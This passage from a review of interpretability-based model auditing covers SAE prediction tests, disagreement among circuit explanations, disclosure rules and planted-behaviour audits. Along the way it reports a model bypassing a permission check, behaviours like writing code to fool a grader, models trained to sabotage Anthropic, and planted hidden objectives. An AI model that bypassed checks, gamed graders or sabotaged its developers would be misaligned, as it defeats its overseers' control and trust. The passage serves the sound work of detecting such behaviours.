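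For the test, an agent saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15. Some agents could also consult an SAE up to five times, each time seeing the 15 most active latents at up to 32 tokens. Others could consult one of two tools that describe activations in words. Agents predicted no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone, whether the model under study was Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B. This held for predicting agents from three families of AI models.

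The tools' output almost always included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The output of one verbal tool included a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. This is expected of tools that only read activations, because a list of active latents shows what the model represents at each token but not whether the answer depends on any of them, which is determined by later computation.

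The test excluded patching and steering because an agent that could intervene might have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have better-defined representations. They still recommend treating causal claims from such tools as only suggestive, including claims in reports developers publish with new models. One such report says that a model regarded its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check otherwise, and that the readings provide limited evidence for that.

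### One behaviour, many filed explanations

Two competent auditors who examine the same model should reach compatible conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tests whether this holds for circuits, using GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It simulates analysts who make different but defensible choices on seven points, such as the search method, the values that replace removed activations, and the measure of success. Every option comes from a published implementation.

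Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of choices, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The statement names the layers where the circuit is mainly located (early, middle or late) and says whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. If n_c of the N circuits lead to statement c, the share of pairs with different statements is

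F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The next table gives this share under increasingly strict controls.

| Comparison | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All choices vary | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
| Circuit size left out of the statement | 57.3% |
| Size left out and also held fixed | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, size left out and held fixed | 38.2% |

The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, was that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers. The next, from 28.5%, was that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers. Mahale considers the two contradictory. They are as written, but part of the conflict may arise because each statement has to give one dominant band of layers. The IOI circuit described in 2022 works in several steps, from heads that detect the repeated name to later heads that copy the other one. A small circuit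 might consist mostly of the final step and a large one might include much of what comes before, so requiring a single location can produce incompatible statements about them.

Differences in circuit size can't fully explain the disagreement, because 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers when the circuits were the same size. The rate was higher among the smaller circuits, since this average includes the largest ones, with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, which all led to the same statement. But the discovered circuits agreed more often than random ones, so they carry some information about the model.

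Mahale also disputes the view of Bayat Makou and colleagues that different circuits for a behaviour can be interchangeable. For each pair of circuits, Mahale compared which test sentences they got right. The two results matched on 60.3% of sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally unrelated, so the statements are not just different descriptions of one mechanism.

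The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and accuracy at some sizes was as low as 51%, about chance for a choice between two names. Circuits performing at chance will be uncorrelated whatever the model does. Where accuracy reached 95%, verdicts matched on up to 92% of sentences, and the low kappa there mainly reflects errors on different sentences. The earlier work on interchangeable circuits also used a different task and different models. The two findings can both be true, and neither settles whether accurate IOI circuits share a mechanism.

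The figure of 73.2% is not an estimate for circuits in general. The study has a single author and covers one small model and one task. The threshold excluded 52.3% of the combinations, unevenly across the four measures of success, so one measure accounts for about half of the remaining circuits instead of a quarter. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared.

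Mahale is concerned with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". This wording doesn't mention circuits, though a provider might offer one as evidence. According to the National Law Review, after an amendment in July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. For AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a date also given in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026).

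Mahale proposes a rule for such filings. The provider lists all the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, runs them, and reports the share π* that supports the most common statement. The statement is acceptable at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the analyses would have to agree, compared with 41.1% here. Under this rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But the rule measures only consistency, so methods that all fail to detect spread-out properties could easily pass.

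### Stating the assumptions

That gap is one reason to require auditors to state what their methods assume. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes this for all causal claims in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers would say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list its assumptions. They would then test at least one assumption, or say what evidence would count against it, and explain how the conclusion changes if the assumptions fail. The proposal borrows from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect routinely state the conditions under which their data can establish it.

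One assumption, "causal locality", is that individual neurons or small subspaces hold the relevant representation. If this is false, an ablation may have no effect even though the network represents the property. An auditor who reports the null result without stating this assumption is claiming that the property is absent, which the experiment doesn't support.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of them. They report the same for another 30 papers, but the coders for that sample read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would hardly ever show such a section. The smaller audit is therefore better evidence, although one person coded it and the papers were not a random sample. Lin and Liu acknowledge the objection that disclosure could become a ritual, and they want reviewers to distinguish real tests from boilerplate.

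A useful audit disclosure would contain numbers. An auditor might report that they applied an SAE to layer 50 on 50 generic prompts, and that in earlier tests the same procedure found 18 of the 20 planted behaviours that were confined to a small part of the network and 4 of the 20 that were spread out. With real figures in place of these invented ones, a reader could repeat the calculation that gave 4.8% with their own estimate of how many hidden behaviours are spread out.

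### Planted tests that include spread-out properties

Getting such figures requires planted tests that vary the encoding itself. The tests of attribution maps with planted image signals were similar, since they compared a compact tag with a blurred background. For a language model, researchers could plant the same behaviour twice, once confined to a small module by gradient routing and once free to spread through the network. They would confirm the difference by deleting the module, and then compare how often a tool finds each version. Because the behaviour would be the same in both versions, a difference in detection rates would be much better evidence about locality than the AuditBench results.

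Testing an audit on a few models supports only modest claims about it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent audit three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and two harmless models. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The researchers reasonably conclude only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. Even so, if the cases are independent, three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% at the 95% confidence level.

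Models with planted behaviors can also differ in ways unrelated to how they encode those behaviors. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer clinical questions, and found that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that more readily put their bias into words (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor could easily mistake a tool's success on such models for a general ability to find hidden biases.

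### Several units of analysis and behavioural checks

A second way of dividing up the model helps if it has different blind spots. Averages over whole turns, for instance, can reveal a faint but persistent tone that SAEs trained on single tokens miss. Wu and Che add a comparison across models. They train one dictionary on four reference models and fit a linear map D that predicts the audited model's activations h from the dictionary's latents z. They then train a second SAE on the remainder,

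r = h − D z

which contains whatever the reference models' latents can't reconstruct. To test the method, they planted three odd objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in both Mistral and Qwen models. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in the remainder in all six runs, which used three random seeds for each of the two audited models. For Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder that compares two models, and neither recovered the objectives in this way.

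The improvement comes from a better baseline, and the method still assumes that an objective has a recognisable latent at the layer it examines. The remainder is also large, with 59% of the variance in the activations for Mistral, compared with 32% to 53% for the four reference models. Much of it may therefore be ordinary content that the dictionary failed to capture, and each latent in the remainder needs its own explanation and test.

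Behavioural checks are the most direct way to follow up a lead found in a model's internals. They require no assumption about where the model stores anything, and they can confirm that a property is present or that a change to the prompt matters. In the Gemma example, renaming two parameters settled a causal question without relying on a list of latents.

An audit that uses a localized method can't show that a behaviour is absent on prompts nobody tried. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) partly addresses this. Its method fine-tunes a small number of parameters on data similar to a suspected behaviour, then uses how the model learns to determine whether the behaviour was already there. The auditor doesn't need to know which prompts trigger the behaviour, but needs a separate data set for each suspicion. The paper acknowledges that it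 has not established the method's rates of false alarms and misses, so an auditor can't turn a clean result into a probability that the behaviour is absent.
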